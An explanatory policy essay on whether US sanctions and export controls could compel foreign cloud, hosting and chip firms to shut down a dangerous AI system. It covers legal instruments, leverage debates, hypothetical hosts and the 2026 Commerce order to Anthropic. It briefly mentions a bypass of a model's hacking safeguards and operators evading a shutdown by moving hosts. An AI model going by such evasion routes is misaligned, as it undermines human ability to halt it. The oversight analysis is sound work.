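# Can sanctions and export controls force foreign cloud, hosting and chip firms to suspend an AI system?

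## The problem and the instruments

Economic sanctions are government restrictions on payments, trade and other dealings with particular foreign people, companies or states. Export controls are rules about which goods, software and technology may go to which buyers without a licence. The United States can use both to put pressure on firms far outside its borders, because so much trade is paid for in dollars and most advanced AI chips depend on American designs, software or tools. Governments have used these powers against banks, metal producers and telecoms companies. Whether they could also use them to get a dangerous AI system switched off abroad is a newer question that is harder than it looks.

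Suppose an AI system is doing serious damage, or is about to, and it runs on machines in a country whose government refuses to stop it or forbids local firms to do so. Call that country a non-cooperating state. Other governments have no police there and no right to enter the building where the machines are. But they can put pressure on the businesses that support the system, especially infrastructure firms, which supply what an AI system runs on. These include cloud providers, hosting firms, data-centre operators and chip makers. Many of them want dollars, American components and foreign customers, and an outside government can threaten their access to all three.

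No government is known to have used such threats to stop an AI system in a state that refused. Evidence about whether they would work has to come from other industries, so applying it to AI is an inference.

The closest precedent occurred inside the United States. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic that it needed licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) calls this the first time the government had used export controls to pull a working AI model off the market. The government later reversed the order. Anthropic is an American company, which the government could command directly, and the order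 restricted who could use the models without requiring any machine to stop computing. The episode therefore does not prove that foreign firms could be forced to suspend an AI system within days.

### Who can stop the machines

Only a few parties can shut down an AI system or cut it off. The model's operator can shut down the software. The cloud provider or hosting firm that rents out the machines can close the account and end the jobs running on it. The data centre's owner can power down the racks. The electricity company can cut the supply, but other tenants would also lose power, and backup generators may keep the data centre running for a while. A network supplier can cut the connection, which may isolate the system from its users but leaves it running.

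*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes regulating AI through cloud providers. Providers could keep records, check what customers are doing and enforce rules, for instance by disabling a system that has become uncontrollable and behaves like a computer worm. Heim and colleagues also point out that some AI companies run their own data centres, which leaves an outside government with no separate provider to pressure. The scheme assumes a regulator with authority over the provider. Many countries would also need to adopt it, as Heim and colleagues concede, because AI work could otherwise move to places with laxer oversight, and a non-cooperating state is such a place.

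Everyone else, including banks, software vendors, foreign governments and even chip makers, can only apply pressure. A chip maker can refuse further sales, but it ordinarily can't turn off chips it has already delivered. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) would like hardware that allows remote shutdown of large clusters, but they acknowledge that not all mechanisms requiring hardware changes are ready for use. Outside pressure therefore works indirectly. The US government threatens a bank or chip supplier, and that company's refusal to do business hurts a cloud provider. The decision to stop the computing job then falls to someone at the cloud provider, who usually lives and works under the law of the government that wants the system to keep running.

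### The instruments

Two American agencies hold most of the tools. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs sanctions, most of them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls.

**Primary sanctions** are OFAC prohibitions that apply to people and transactions already under US jurisdiction. According to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), they bind US citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, everyone inside the United States, and American companies, including their foreign branches. The programmes on Cuba, Iran and North Korea also cover certain foreign companies that Americans own or control. Foreigners may not cause an American to break the rules.

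**SDN listing** puts a person or company on OFAC's list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (the SDN List). Americans must then freeze any of the listed party's property that they hold or that comes into the United States, and they generally may not deal with the party. The same restrictions cover any company in which blocked persons together own half or more. Under a freeze, unlike a seizure, the owner keeps title to the property but loses the use of it, as OFAC explains. A server hall in a non-cooperating state is normally outside the United States and not held by Americans, so a listing would leave its machines running.

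Through **secondary sanctions**, the US government (OFAC and the State Department) threatens to penalise non-American banks and companies for dealing with a target, even where the deal has no American link. The foreign firm may itself be put on a sanctions list or face a narrower penalty. OFAC notes that explicit threats of secondary sanctions were once limited to a few programmes, such as the one on Iran, but have become more common. Most programmes have always allowed it to sanction foreigners for giving "material support" to a sanctioned party. A foreign company that ignores the threat may break no law at home, so it can weigh the loss from being penalised against the loss from complying. Secondary sanctions are therefore less certain to work than an order.

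**Loss of correspondent accounts** is a secondary sanction on foreign banks. A correspondent account is one that a foreign bank holds at a US bank to make and receive dollar payments. Under a sanctions regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile, a site carrying US trade rules, the Treasury Secretary can impose strict conditions on a foreign bank's accounts or forbid US banks to keep them, and the bank's name then goes on a public list. Since December 2023, foreign banks have risked secondary sanctions for handling certain transactions with "Russia's military-industrial base". OFAC later expanded the definition of that phrase to cover everyone designated under one of its Russia orders, according to Mondaq's *OFAC Expands Secondary Sanctions Targeting FFIs Transacting With Sanctioned Russian Persons*. The prohibition itself binds US banks. It affects a hosting firm only if the firm's own bank drops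 it for fear of sanctions or can no longer process its dollar payments.

Under **Entity Listing**, anyone who wants to send controlled goods or technology to a party on BIS's Entity List first needs a licence, which BIS can refuse. The rule restricts the listed firm's supply by binding its sellers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which compares ways of controlling AI through its chips, describes the Entity List and the export classifications for advanced chips as the most fully operational hardware control today, but notes documented evasion by re-export through third countries.

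**The foreign direct product rule (FDPR)** extends BIS's licence requirement to goods made outside the United States with specified American technology, software or equipment. A chip plant in Asia may therefore need a US licence to serve a customer in China.

To the target, most of these measures look like a **supplier cut-off**, in which a supplier stops delivering goods, software, updates or services, either because the law requires it or out of caution. Chavez observes that the danger comes from relying on American inputs, so a European-owned cloud remains exposed if it runs on American chips or software. He gives the example of the International Criminal Court, whose prosecutor, Karim Khan, reportedly lost his Microsoft-hosted email after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. It later corrected this statement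 as inaccurate, after reporting indicated that Microsoft had warned the court to cut him off or lose service entirely.

Suppliers and banks often go further than the law demands and refuse dealings that the sanctions permit, for fear of penalties. This is over-compliance, and it makes sanctions stronger than they are on paper. General licences pull the other way. These are public OFAC permissions for dealings that a sanction would otherwise forbid, and OFAC often issues them to give a target's partners time to wind down. The target's own government may also answer with a blocking order, which forbids people under its jurisdiction to comply with the foreign sanctions. (The name is unlucky, since OFAC also uses "blocking" for the freezing of property.)

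### Harm, changed conduct and suspension

Accounts of sanctions that "worked" tend to run together three different results.

Harm to the firm is the easiest effect to produce. Chavez recounts that in February 2026 the US Treasury proposed barring US banks from holding correspondent accounts for the Swiss bank MBaer. The day after the proposal, MBaer withdrew its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the measure. The case is a clear example of fast and severe harm, though the Swiss order makes it hard to say how much of it the Treasury caused. If MBaer had been a hosting firm with a dangerous AI system on its servers, liquidation alone would not have shut the system down, because a liquidator could have kept the servers running for revenue or the state could have taken them over.

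Changed conduct means that the firm acts differently because of the pressure, for example by selling a subsidiary, replacing its owner, leaving a market or starting to vet its customers. OFAC describes sanctions as a possible way to bring about a positive change in behaviour, and counts such a change as one ground for removing a name from its lists. This aim is reasonable, and it usually leaves room to negotiate how much change is enough and by when.

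Suspending an AI system means stopping its computation on the firm's machines and keeping it stopped. The danger sets the deadline, and the sanctioning government can't extend it. If a cloud provider drops its AI customer after eight months of lost business, but the harm came in the second week, the pressure failed. A provider might also give in to a threat on the first afternoon, before it loses any business. The size of a firm's losses, which is what most reporting on sanctions measures, is therefore a weak guide to whether the firm would suspend a system. The suspension also has to last, and an operator who loses one host may look for another. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that using an AI system takes far less computing power than building one, so many firms around the world can run even the most advanced systems if they get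 hold of the trained model.

### Three hypothetical cases

The chances of suspension depend heavily on who owns the machines and what that owner stands to lose. Three invented cases cover much of this range. In each, the same dangerous system is already running, the local government will not stop it, and the United States demands that it be suspended within days.

- **Case A** is a large Chinese cloud provider. It has customers and branches abroad, uses dollars and buys foreign components, so Washington has plenty to threaten. It also answers to a powerful government that can order it to keep the system on, and that can retaliate.
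- **Case B** is a small hosting firm in a state already under heavy sanctions. OFAC names Cuba, Iran and North Korea as countries under broad prohibitions, along with Crimea and the so-called Donetsk and Luhansk republics in Ukraine; Russia faces narrower ones. The firm has few dollars and no lawful American suppliers. Most of what Washington could threaten to take away, it has already taken.
- **Case C** is a data centre full of US-designed chips in a state that trades with both Washington and Beijing. The owner wants the next generation of chips and the goodwill of its American partners, but the present generation is already bolted into the racks.

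The United Arab Emirates is a rough model for Case C. Chavez reports that the Trump administration promised the Emirates continued access to American chips as long as they keep to agreed security terms, and that officials called the promise "ironclad", although no law backs it. Such a bargain lets Washington use the threat of withdrawing access as leverage, though withdrawing it would somewhat damage Washington's credibility.

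### What AI-governance proposals ask of sanctions

Writers on AI governance have proposed using these instruments for some years, mostly to deal with countries that stay outside an agreement. Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify states for meeting minimum AI safety standards. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified states, and could also withhold specialised chips. Members would enforce these measures through domestic law, and one option is to require them to adopt the necessary laws "after some lead time". Trager and colleagues expect national regulators to respond rapidly to violations by domestic firms. States outside the agreement would instead face the prospect of losing a market, which gives their governments a reason to join but does nothing to stop an AI system that is already running.

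Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, addresses emergencies more directly. His draft commits states to regularly tested plans to "swiftly detect and halt" dangerous AI development or withdraw public access to a model. The duty falls on the treaty's parties, however, and the draft sets out no penalty for a state that never signs. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, briefly proposes export controls on advanced hardware for states that do not join, and sanctions to encourage them to do so.

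*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the fullest sequence of measures. A coalition led by the United States and China would begin with export controls on chips and chip-making equipment against states outside the agreement. If those failed, its members would turn to diplomacy and economic sanctions, and then to other means of disrupting the work. The main text does not estimate how long sanctions would need. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that time could be short, because their plan leaves existing chips in place and a country that decided to break out might move quickly. Their optimism rests on strong verification and political will. Their plan targets the training of new systems, as does that of Al Ramiah and colleagues, who would use export controls and production caps to prevent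 dangerous training runs. Export controls suit that aim, because withholding chips makes most sense against someone who still needs more of them. For an existing system that could do catastrophic harm just by running, Scher and colleagues say that governments would also have to control its use, which would take more invasive measures than the ones they propose.

How quickly an AI system can be suspended gets proper attention only where the government already has authority over the firm. In Miotti's plan, officials would run drills every few months, calling the AI developer or its compute provider to see how long it takes to halt a training run or withdraw a deployed model. He proposes no such drill for sanctions.

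## Four views of what economic pressure can do

Optimists and sceptics about economic pressure draw on older disputes about banks, oil, telecoms and chips, which have produced four positions. Some of these are compatible, since a person can believe both that control of the dollar gives Washington enormous power and that Washington is wasting it. The writers below supply most of the premises, but none discusses forcing a foreign host to switch off an AI system.

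### The chokepoint view

The most optimistic view starts from how economic networks grow. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) traces lasting imbalances of power between states to the shape of the networks that carry money, goods and information. New members, such as banks, tend to connect where many others already have, so a few hubs end up with most of the connections and everyone else has to go through them. SWIFT, the Belgian-based service banks use to send each other payment instructions, linked about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Its founders wanted cheaper and safer messages, and Farrell and Newman describe its dominance as an accident.

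A government with authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also shut others out, or threaten to, which they call the chokepoint effect. In an AI emergency, payment records might reveal which firm is hosting the system and which bank serves that firm, and the threat of exclusion would then give the firm a reason to suspend the system.

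Edward Fishman, who worked on sanctions at the US State and Treasury Departments, brought the idea to a wider public in his book *Chokepoints* (2025). His account starts with Iran. He credits American pressure on multinational banks with helping to bring Iran into negotiations and with constraining parts of its nuclear programme, according to *Ms. Maggie McGinnis reviews “Chokepoints”* (2026).

Applied to a dangerous AI system, the argument runs like this:

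1. Dollar payments and advanced AI chips pass through a few hubs over which the United States has legal authority.
2. A foreign infrastructure firm can't replace either of them in the time that matters.
3. Losing them would cost the firm more than it earns from one AI customer, and more than its own government's favour is worth.
4. The firm has the means to stop the machines itself.
5. Therefore a believable threat will usually get the system suspended, perhaps before any penalty takes effect.

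*How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) reports that the dollar features in nearly 90 per cent of foreign exchange transactions and that one American company, Nvidia, has more than 85 per cent of the market for AI chips. Firms can react to a threat quickly. During the war that began in February 2026, Iran struck a small number of ships in the Strait of Hormuz with cheap drones and missiles, and shipowners were then unwilling to send tankers carrying other Gulf states' oil through the strait. Fishman likens this to financial sanctions, which also work by changing the risks that private firms see. But a shipowner who keeps a tanker in port isn't disobeying its own government, so the comparison doesn't show that a firm would disobey its government to keep its access to dollars.

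Farrell and Newman's theory applies only if a state has jurisdiction over the hub and domestic laws and agencies that let it give the order. They compared finance, where the United States and its allies could both watch and exclude, with the internet. There Washington could watch, but in 2019 it had no institutions for making American online companies cut foreigners off. The order to Anthropic in June 2026 suggests that this gap has narrowed for AI models, but it is still partly open for rented computing. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, explains that BIS could attach conditions on remote use when it licenses chip exports to foreign data centres, but historically has not done so. The House of Representatives has passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would treat remote access to chips as an export.

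Fishman also says a true chokepoint has to pass three tests: one country or a group of close allies holds a near monopoly, the target can't find substitutes in the short term, and the controlling side can do far more harm than it suffers. American tariffs usually fail the first test, because the United States takes only about 13 per cent of the world's imports. China's hold on medical masks failed the second, because American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year of the Covid outbreak. Cloud computing is a middling case on market share, since Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle together have over 70 per cent of the world market, well short of the roughly 90 per cent Fishman has in mind.

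The firm hosting a dangerous system in a non-cooperating state probably isn't one of those four. In that case, Washington controls only the host's inputs. The host already has its chips, so the chokepoint argument is stronger for payments than for hardware, at least over a few days. Farrell and Newman would also expect chokepoints to achieve little where a state has few ties to the world economy, as with the small hosting firm in Case B.

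### The workaround view

Economic pressure can do great damage without achieving its purpose. The political scientist Robert Pape expressed this doubt in a 1997 article, "Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work", and he and other scholars still disagree about how often sanctions succeed. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, accepts that network power is real but thinks governments use it badly. He notes that the first Trump administration's measures threatened to bankrupt the Russian aluminium company Rusal and the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE, and that the administration neither anticipated nor intended either result. He calls the overall return on its coercion "paltry". A government that can't foresee whether its measures will ruin a company is poorly placed to make that company take a specific action on a given day.

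The argument against relying on pressure for suspension goes as follows:

1. Pressure imposes a loss, but the target chooses how to reduce it.
2. The target often has cheaper ways of doing so than obeying, such as other suppliers, front companies, new payment channels or help from the state.
3. These workarounds appear about as fast as a sanctioning government can close them.
4. Suspension requires one specific act, soon, and it has to last as long as the danger does.
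5. Therefore pressure will weaken the firm and may change its conduct over months or years, but it will seldom stop the system in time.

The sanctions that the US Treasury imposed on 24 August 2026 illustrate the point about speed. They penalised dozens of people and companies, many of them in China and Hong Kong, for helping Iran. The Treasury alleged that one Hong Kong intermediary had helped to buy laser-optics equipment for an Iranian university with defence links, and that other small companies had each paid tens of thousands of dollars into the network. In The Business Times' *US ‘D-Day’ Iran sanctions hit dozens of Chinese firms*, Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, who tracks Chinese investment abroad, said the listed companies belonged to "a universe of tens of thousands". He called sanctions on named entities "meaningless" because substitutes appear faster than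 Washington can list the originals.

Scissors was talking about traders and payment fronts, which need little more than a registration and a bank account. A data centre takes far more to set up. His point applies better to the operator of the AI system, who rents machines and can rent others. Tan describes how foreign users could spread their computing over several clusters, hide behind shell companies and mask their location. The operator need not break the law. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre, and American rules allowed it.

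Holders of the chokepoint view concede much of this. Fishman writes that a target begins adapting as soon as a restriction takes effect, and he mentions a master's degree in sanctions evasion at a prestigious Russian university. He therefore advises against tightening restrictions gradually. Drezner grants that sanctions which exploit America's central place in finance are harder to evade and do more damage than ordinary ones. The disagreement is mainly about timing and about how much a target would lose by complying. Most of the evidence on resistance comes from governments that refused to give up a weapons programme or a piece of territory. A company that has to drop one customer gives up much less, and it may decide that complying would hurt it less than trying to evade the restriction.

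### The home-state view

So far the firm has been the one choosing. It may not get to choose. The case for thinking so is short:

1. The machines, the building and the staff are within the physical reach of the home government.
2. That government can jail a manager who switches the system off, or send somebody to switch it on again, while a foreign government can only withhold money and goods.
3. It can make up part of the firm's losses with subsidies, state contracts or credit from a domestic bank.
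4. A firm caught between opposite orders will follow the government that can use force on its premises.
5. Therefore the system will stop only if the home government agrees, and pressure on the firm matters only so far as it changes that government's mind.

American officials reason in much the same way about Chinese companies. Drezner recounts that TikTok's owners repeatedly denied that they would give user data to the Chinese government, but people in Washington still worried that Beijing could compel TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, to share it. If Beijing can make ByteDance hand over data against its commercial interest, it can presumably make a cloud provider keep a machine running. European officials apply the same logic to American firms. Chavez describes a proposed EU law on cloud and AI services based on the premise that a provider under US law must obey US orders, regardless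 of its contracts.

The weak point is the assumption that the home government doesn't mind what happens to its firms. Farrell and Newman expect a state's resistance to depend partly on how independent it is from businesses that want to keep their access to the hubs. Where banks, exporters and cloud companies have influence over the government, it has reason to care about their losses, so a threat to the firm may work by putting pressure on the government. This seems more likely in Case C, where the state wants good relations with Washington, than in Case A. It would also take longer than contacting the data centre directly.

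### Whether the measures are lawful

The home state can also argue that the sanctions are unlawful. The Chinese government maintains that sanctions without the authority of the UN Security Council have no basis in international law, and it condemns American penalties on foreign firms as "long-arm jurisdiction". It can act on that position by issuing a blocking order that forbids the firm to comply with the sanctions.

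Lawyers on the American side have several answers. International law lets a state regulate its own territory and nationals, and also conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. The protective principle lets it legislate against some foreign conduct that threatens its security, such as espionage or the forging of its currency. The United States defends the foreign direct product rule on grounds like these. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade also lets members take action they consider necessary for their "essential security interests". The defence of secondary sanctions is simpler. It holds that the United States is only deciding who may use American banks and markets, and that no country is obliged to let a foreign company hold an account in its currency.

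Critics reply that threatening to ruin a firm unless it gives up a trade that is lawful in its own country is effectively a command. Both allies and rivals of the United States have made this complaint. When Washington reimposed sanctions on firms dealing with Iran in 2018, the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet", as Farrell and Newman report.

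A more technical objection to the product rule is that it has lost its connection with dangerous goods. Seagate, a disk-drive maker incorporated in Ireland, lawfully shipped machines to its factories in Singapore and used them to make ordinary hard drives, which were not a controlled product. But the machines were made with controlled American technology, so Seagate broke the rule when it sold the drives to Huawei. Critics also point out that the United States suspended a 2025 extension of the Entity List to listed companies' affiliates as part of a bargain with China. They argue that if a government will trade a security rule for economic concessions, security may not have been the reason for the rule. In a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a World Trade Organization panel left states wide freedom to define their essential security interests but required them to do so in good faith.

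A demand to stop an AI system would probably fit the protective principle far better than a ban on selling hard drives if the system was breaking into American hospitals, but not if the objection was that it outsold American ones. The legal merits are unlikely to delay Washington in either case, because foreign governments have no effective court in which to challenge the demand, and companies' challenges in American courts are unlikely to succeed. The merits matter more abroad, where a weak legal claim makes it easier for a firm's home government to forbid compliance and for allies to stay out of the dispute.

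### The dependence view

Suppose the chokepoint view is right about how strong American leverage is. Using it may still be a mistake, because Washington might not be able to use it twice. People who want to keep selling American technology to China argue along these lines:

1. Washington can threaten to withhold only what foreign firms still need from it.
2. Every use of that threat gives the target, and anyone watching, a reason to find substitutes.
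3. Selling chips and cloud access removes some of that reason.
4. Leverage that Washington spends on lesser quarrels won't be there in an emergency.
5. Therefore the best chance of forcing a suspension later comes from selling now and holding the threat in reserve.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke crudely of getting China "addicted" to American chips. Nvidia contends that broad access to American computing ties foreign developers to American technology. Tan applies the idea to the cloud, arguing that a cut-off could quickly curb China's AI capacity if its development became more threatening, but that Washington can use it only once. Fishman thinks the right policy depends on the goal. To deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, he would have Washington increase China's dependence and save the cut-off as a threat. He would have it cut off the technology beforehand if the goal were to make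 an invasion less likely to succeed. An AI emergency is closer to the deterrence case, because Washington would again need a threat it could still make when the emergency came.

There is decent evidence that using economic leverage erodes it. After the United States sanctioned Russia in 2014, China began building its own payment system, CIPS, which now has roughly 1,700 participating institutions in more than 120 countries. CIPS is much smaller than SWIFT, and Fishman sees it as an insurance policy that China could expand in a crisis. Farrell and Newman report that when the United States cut ZTE off from its suppliers, the Chinese government began to rethink its reliance on foreign chip makers. Huawei's later recovery fits the same pattern.

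Allies also hedge against American economic pressure. After the Anthropic order, the European lawmaker Christophe Grudler said that the United States held a real "kill-switch" over essential technologies. In a cable of 16 July 2026, which Reuters saw and The Jerusalem Post reported, the State Department told American diplomats to deny that any such switch existed. But Fishman notes that the dollar's share of international payments rose in the three years after the G7 countries froze Russia's central bank reserves. The euro, the pound and the yen had become just as risky to hold, so switching to them would not have avoided the risk. Leverage may last longer when allies use it together.

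Critics of the policy towards China say the country's dependence is shrinking anyway. Tan reports that Beijing requires its technology companies to adopt more Chinese chips, and that it gave a lukewarm response when the Trump administration offered Nvidia's H200 processors. In the critics' view, restraint preserves little, while American computing power helps Chinese developers catch up. Advocates of cloud controls add that a company that can rent the best chips has less need to buy them, so open cloud access weakens the threat to refuse chip licences. More generally, Fishman told the Brussels Economic Security Review that countries can have only two of three things at once: economic security, economic interdependence and geopolitical competition. If he is right, a rival will try to end its dependence whatever Washington sells it.

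For the narrower purpose of stopping a dangerous system, chips and cloud access should be considered separately, though the debate about China often combines them. Once a chip is sold, someone else has it, and selling chips to preserve leverage also supplies hardware on which the dangerous system might run. A rented chip stays with its owner, who can end the job, and the US government can order an American owner to do so. The case for preserving dependence is therefore much stronger for renting out computing than for selling chips, although the operator of a system that other governments want stopped would have good reason to avoid American providers.

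### Where the views part

Evidence from other industries can help to choose between these positions on six questions.

- How fast can American law reach a foreign firm? If officials can act within days and firms respond at once, the chokepoint view gains. Long preparation, or a generous period for winding down, favours the workaround view, because the target will use the time.
- Has pressure made firms perform a specific act, as opposed to losing money? Examples of prompt and exact obedience would favour the chokepoint view. Ruined firms that never did what Washington wanted, or firms that bargained for something less, would favour the workaround view.
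- What does a cut-off do to a system already running? If the machines fail quickly without outside support, the chokepoint view hardly needs the firm's consent. If they run on for months, the home-state view gains, and so does the critics' case against selling chips to preserve leverage.
- How much do the likely hosts need dollars, American parts and foreign customers? Heavy need favours the chokepoint view, and little need favours the home-state view. Need that has fallen after each past use of pressure is what the dependence view predicts.
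- Whom does a firm obey when two governments give opposite orders? Firms that have defied their own government to keep their dollar accounts would be good evidence for the chokepoint view. Firms that have accepted American penalties and stayed in line at home would support the home-state view.
- Would the sanctioning state accept the cost? The August 2026 measures spared China's large banks, and China can retaliate: by Tan's figures it makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, which American defence firms need. A Washington that would go ahead regardless favours the chokepoint view. If it would hesitate, the home-state view gains, because a government that expects Washington to back down can safely tell its firms to ignore the threat. Hesitation also hurts the dependence view, since leverage held in reserve is worth little if nobody believes that Washington will use it.

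## How fast US law can act against a foreign firm

A US sanctions or export-control order can take effect as soon as an official signs it. It takes longer for officials to gather evidence and find a suitable legal power beforehand, and for banks and suppliers to carry out the order afterwards.

### Routes through the White House and the Treasury

**A new executive order.** Under IEEPA, the President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then sign an executive order that freezes foreign-owned property under US jurisdiction, forbids dealings with its owners, and lets the Treasury add targets later. The law sets no standard of proof for the emergency. The President must consult Congress beforehand where possible and report to it immediately, but he needs nobody's approval. Targets usually get no advance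 warning, because the order includes a finding that warning them would let them move their money.

Officials can do all this in a day if they have seen the crisis coming. On 21 February 2022, Vladimir Putin recognised two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine as independent states, and President Biden signed an order against most American trade and investment there the same day. The White House said it had anticipated the move. The order applied at once, but OFAC also issued a general licence that gave many companies until 23 March to wind down existing business.

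**A designation under an existing order.** If an earlier order already covers the conduct, OFAC can designate the firm without any action by the President. OFAC's staff write up the evidence, government lawyers review it, and OFAC consults other departments before signing. OFAC needs only reason to believe that the firm meets the order's criteria, and it may rely on classified material that the firm never sees. The firm gets no warning, and the freeze binds Americans as soon as OFAC acts. The firm can petition for removal later. Preparing a file on an unfamiliar firm can easily take weeks or months, though the law allows OFAC to do it in days.

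Executive Order 13694 is the existing order most likely to cover an AI host. President Obama signed it in April 2015 to target foreign hacking, and later presidents amended it. It applies to "cyber-enabled activities" that come largely from abroad, are reasonably likely to pose a significant threat to the United States, and cause one of several specified harms, such as disrupting critical infrastructure or stealing money or trade secrets. OFAC can also list anyone who materially assists such activities or provides goods or services in support of them.

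If the AI system was breaking into American hospitals, the order would fit well. A cloud provider that rents out the machines is providing a service, and in February 2025 OFAC used the order against Zservers, a Russian hosting firm that served a ransomware gang. A large provider would have a better defence than Zservers, since it may not know what one customer among thousands is doing. A formal American warning would weaken that defence, because the provider would then know what it was supporting. OFAC also wouldn't have to decide which person was responsible for the AI system's behaviour, because the order covers support for the activity itself. Applying the order to an AI system's host is an inference from its wording, and OFAC is not known to have used it against the host of an autonomous AI system.

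The order fits less well when the danger isn't hacking. A system helping someone make a pathogen might fall under Executive Order 13382, which deals with weapons of mass destruction. A training run that might produce a dangerous model next month would be hard to fit under either order, and the President would probably have to sign a new one.

**Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act** targets foreign banks, such as one that serves the cloud provider. The Treasury's financial-crime bureau, FinCEN, must first consult other agencies and find reasonable grounds for calling the bank a "primary money laundering concern". It can then order American banks to keep extra records on the foreign bank for up to 120 days. To forbid American banks from holding correspondent accounts for the foreign bank, FinCEN must issue a regulation, which normally means publishing a proposal and inviting comments.

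Cutting a foreign bank off from the US financial system can take years. FinCEN proposed doing this to FBME, a Tanzanian-chartered bank that did most of its business in Cyprus, in July 2014. A judge blocked the final rule in August 2015, and FinCEN issued a revised rule in March 2016. The proposal alone can do great damage, as MBaer's liquidation suggests. But hosting a dangerous AI system isn't money laundering, so FinCEN would need evidence that the provider's bank was involved in laundering.

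### Routes through the Commerce Department

Most US regulators must publish a proposed rule, invite comments and usually wait 30 days before the final rule takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from these steps, because exporters could otherwise ship the goods during the comment period. It also exempts them from the usual court review of whether an agency acted reasonably. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or had no authority at all, but these claims are harder to win.

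The End-User Review Committee decides which foreign firms go on the Entity List. Its members come from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and sometimes the Treasury. A majority vote can add a firm, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. To add a firm, the committee needs "specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable cause to believe the firm has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. It ordinarily votes within 30 days of a proposal and can vote sooner. The firm has no right to a hearing beforehand. BIS then publishes the addition as a final rule, which usually takes effect the same day, though BIS often lets goods already in transit arrive.

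The standard of proof for listing a company is low. In November 2026, BIS listed seven companies in Southeast Asia, including Megaspeed, a cloud company already under investigation, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, the Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. According to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, BIS cited a significant risk that the companies were or could become involved in diverting advanced computing products, but detailed no violation by Apex. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips. A provider that knowingly kept a dangerous AI system running would probably meet this standard more easily than the criteria in the cyber order.

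BIS can use an **"is informed" letter** to tell a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. A senior BIS official makes the decision after finding an unacceptable risk that the goods or technology will serve a forbidden purpose, such as military intelligence. Officials can give the instruction by telephone and confirm it in writing within two working days. It takes effect at once and binds only the recipient.

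Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes such letters as a fairly regular tool for stopping sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often ahead of a public rule. In November 2024, Reuters reported that BIS had sent one to the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, which then told affected Chinese customers that it would stop supplying them with certain advanced chips within days. A foreign firm can therefore obey such a letter very quickly, but TSMC depends on American equipment, its government is friendly to Washington, and it only had to withhold future deliveries. In Case A, the large Chinese cloud provider, BIS would write to the provider's suppliers.

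**A temporary denial order.** The head of BIS's enforcement arm can forbid everyone to supply or service American-controlled goods for a firm. He can do so without hearing the firm, for up to 180 days at a time, and the order takes effect immediately. BIS must show that the order is necessary to prevent an "imminent violation" of the export rules, however, and running a dangerous AI system on lawfully bought chips doesn't violate them. This route is therefore useful mainly against a host that got its chips by evading controls. (ZTE's 2018 cut-off came from an ordinary denial order, after BIS found that the company had broken a settlement.)

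### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

The fastest recent case involved an "is informed" letter. It arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it. The letter covered two versions of a model that Anthropic had released three days earlier: Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was for selected cybersecurity partners.

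News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes a copy of the letter that Bloomberg saw. The licence requirement applied "until further notice" and covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply, but it seems to have taken longer. Willison (2026), a programmer whose script queried Fable 5 about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. According to a notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), Anthropic also asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026) reports that Notion, which offered Fable 5 inside its own software, had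 switched it off by 11:04 pm. The obligation therefore passed from the developer to its distributors and customers within one evening.

Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking, and the government raised the matter before it sent the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the administration's account, given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that it refused. Anthropic maintained that the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Even if officials began negotiating on the day of release, they went from raising the concern to issuing a binding order in about three days.

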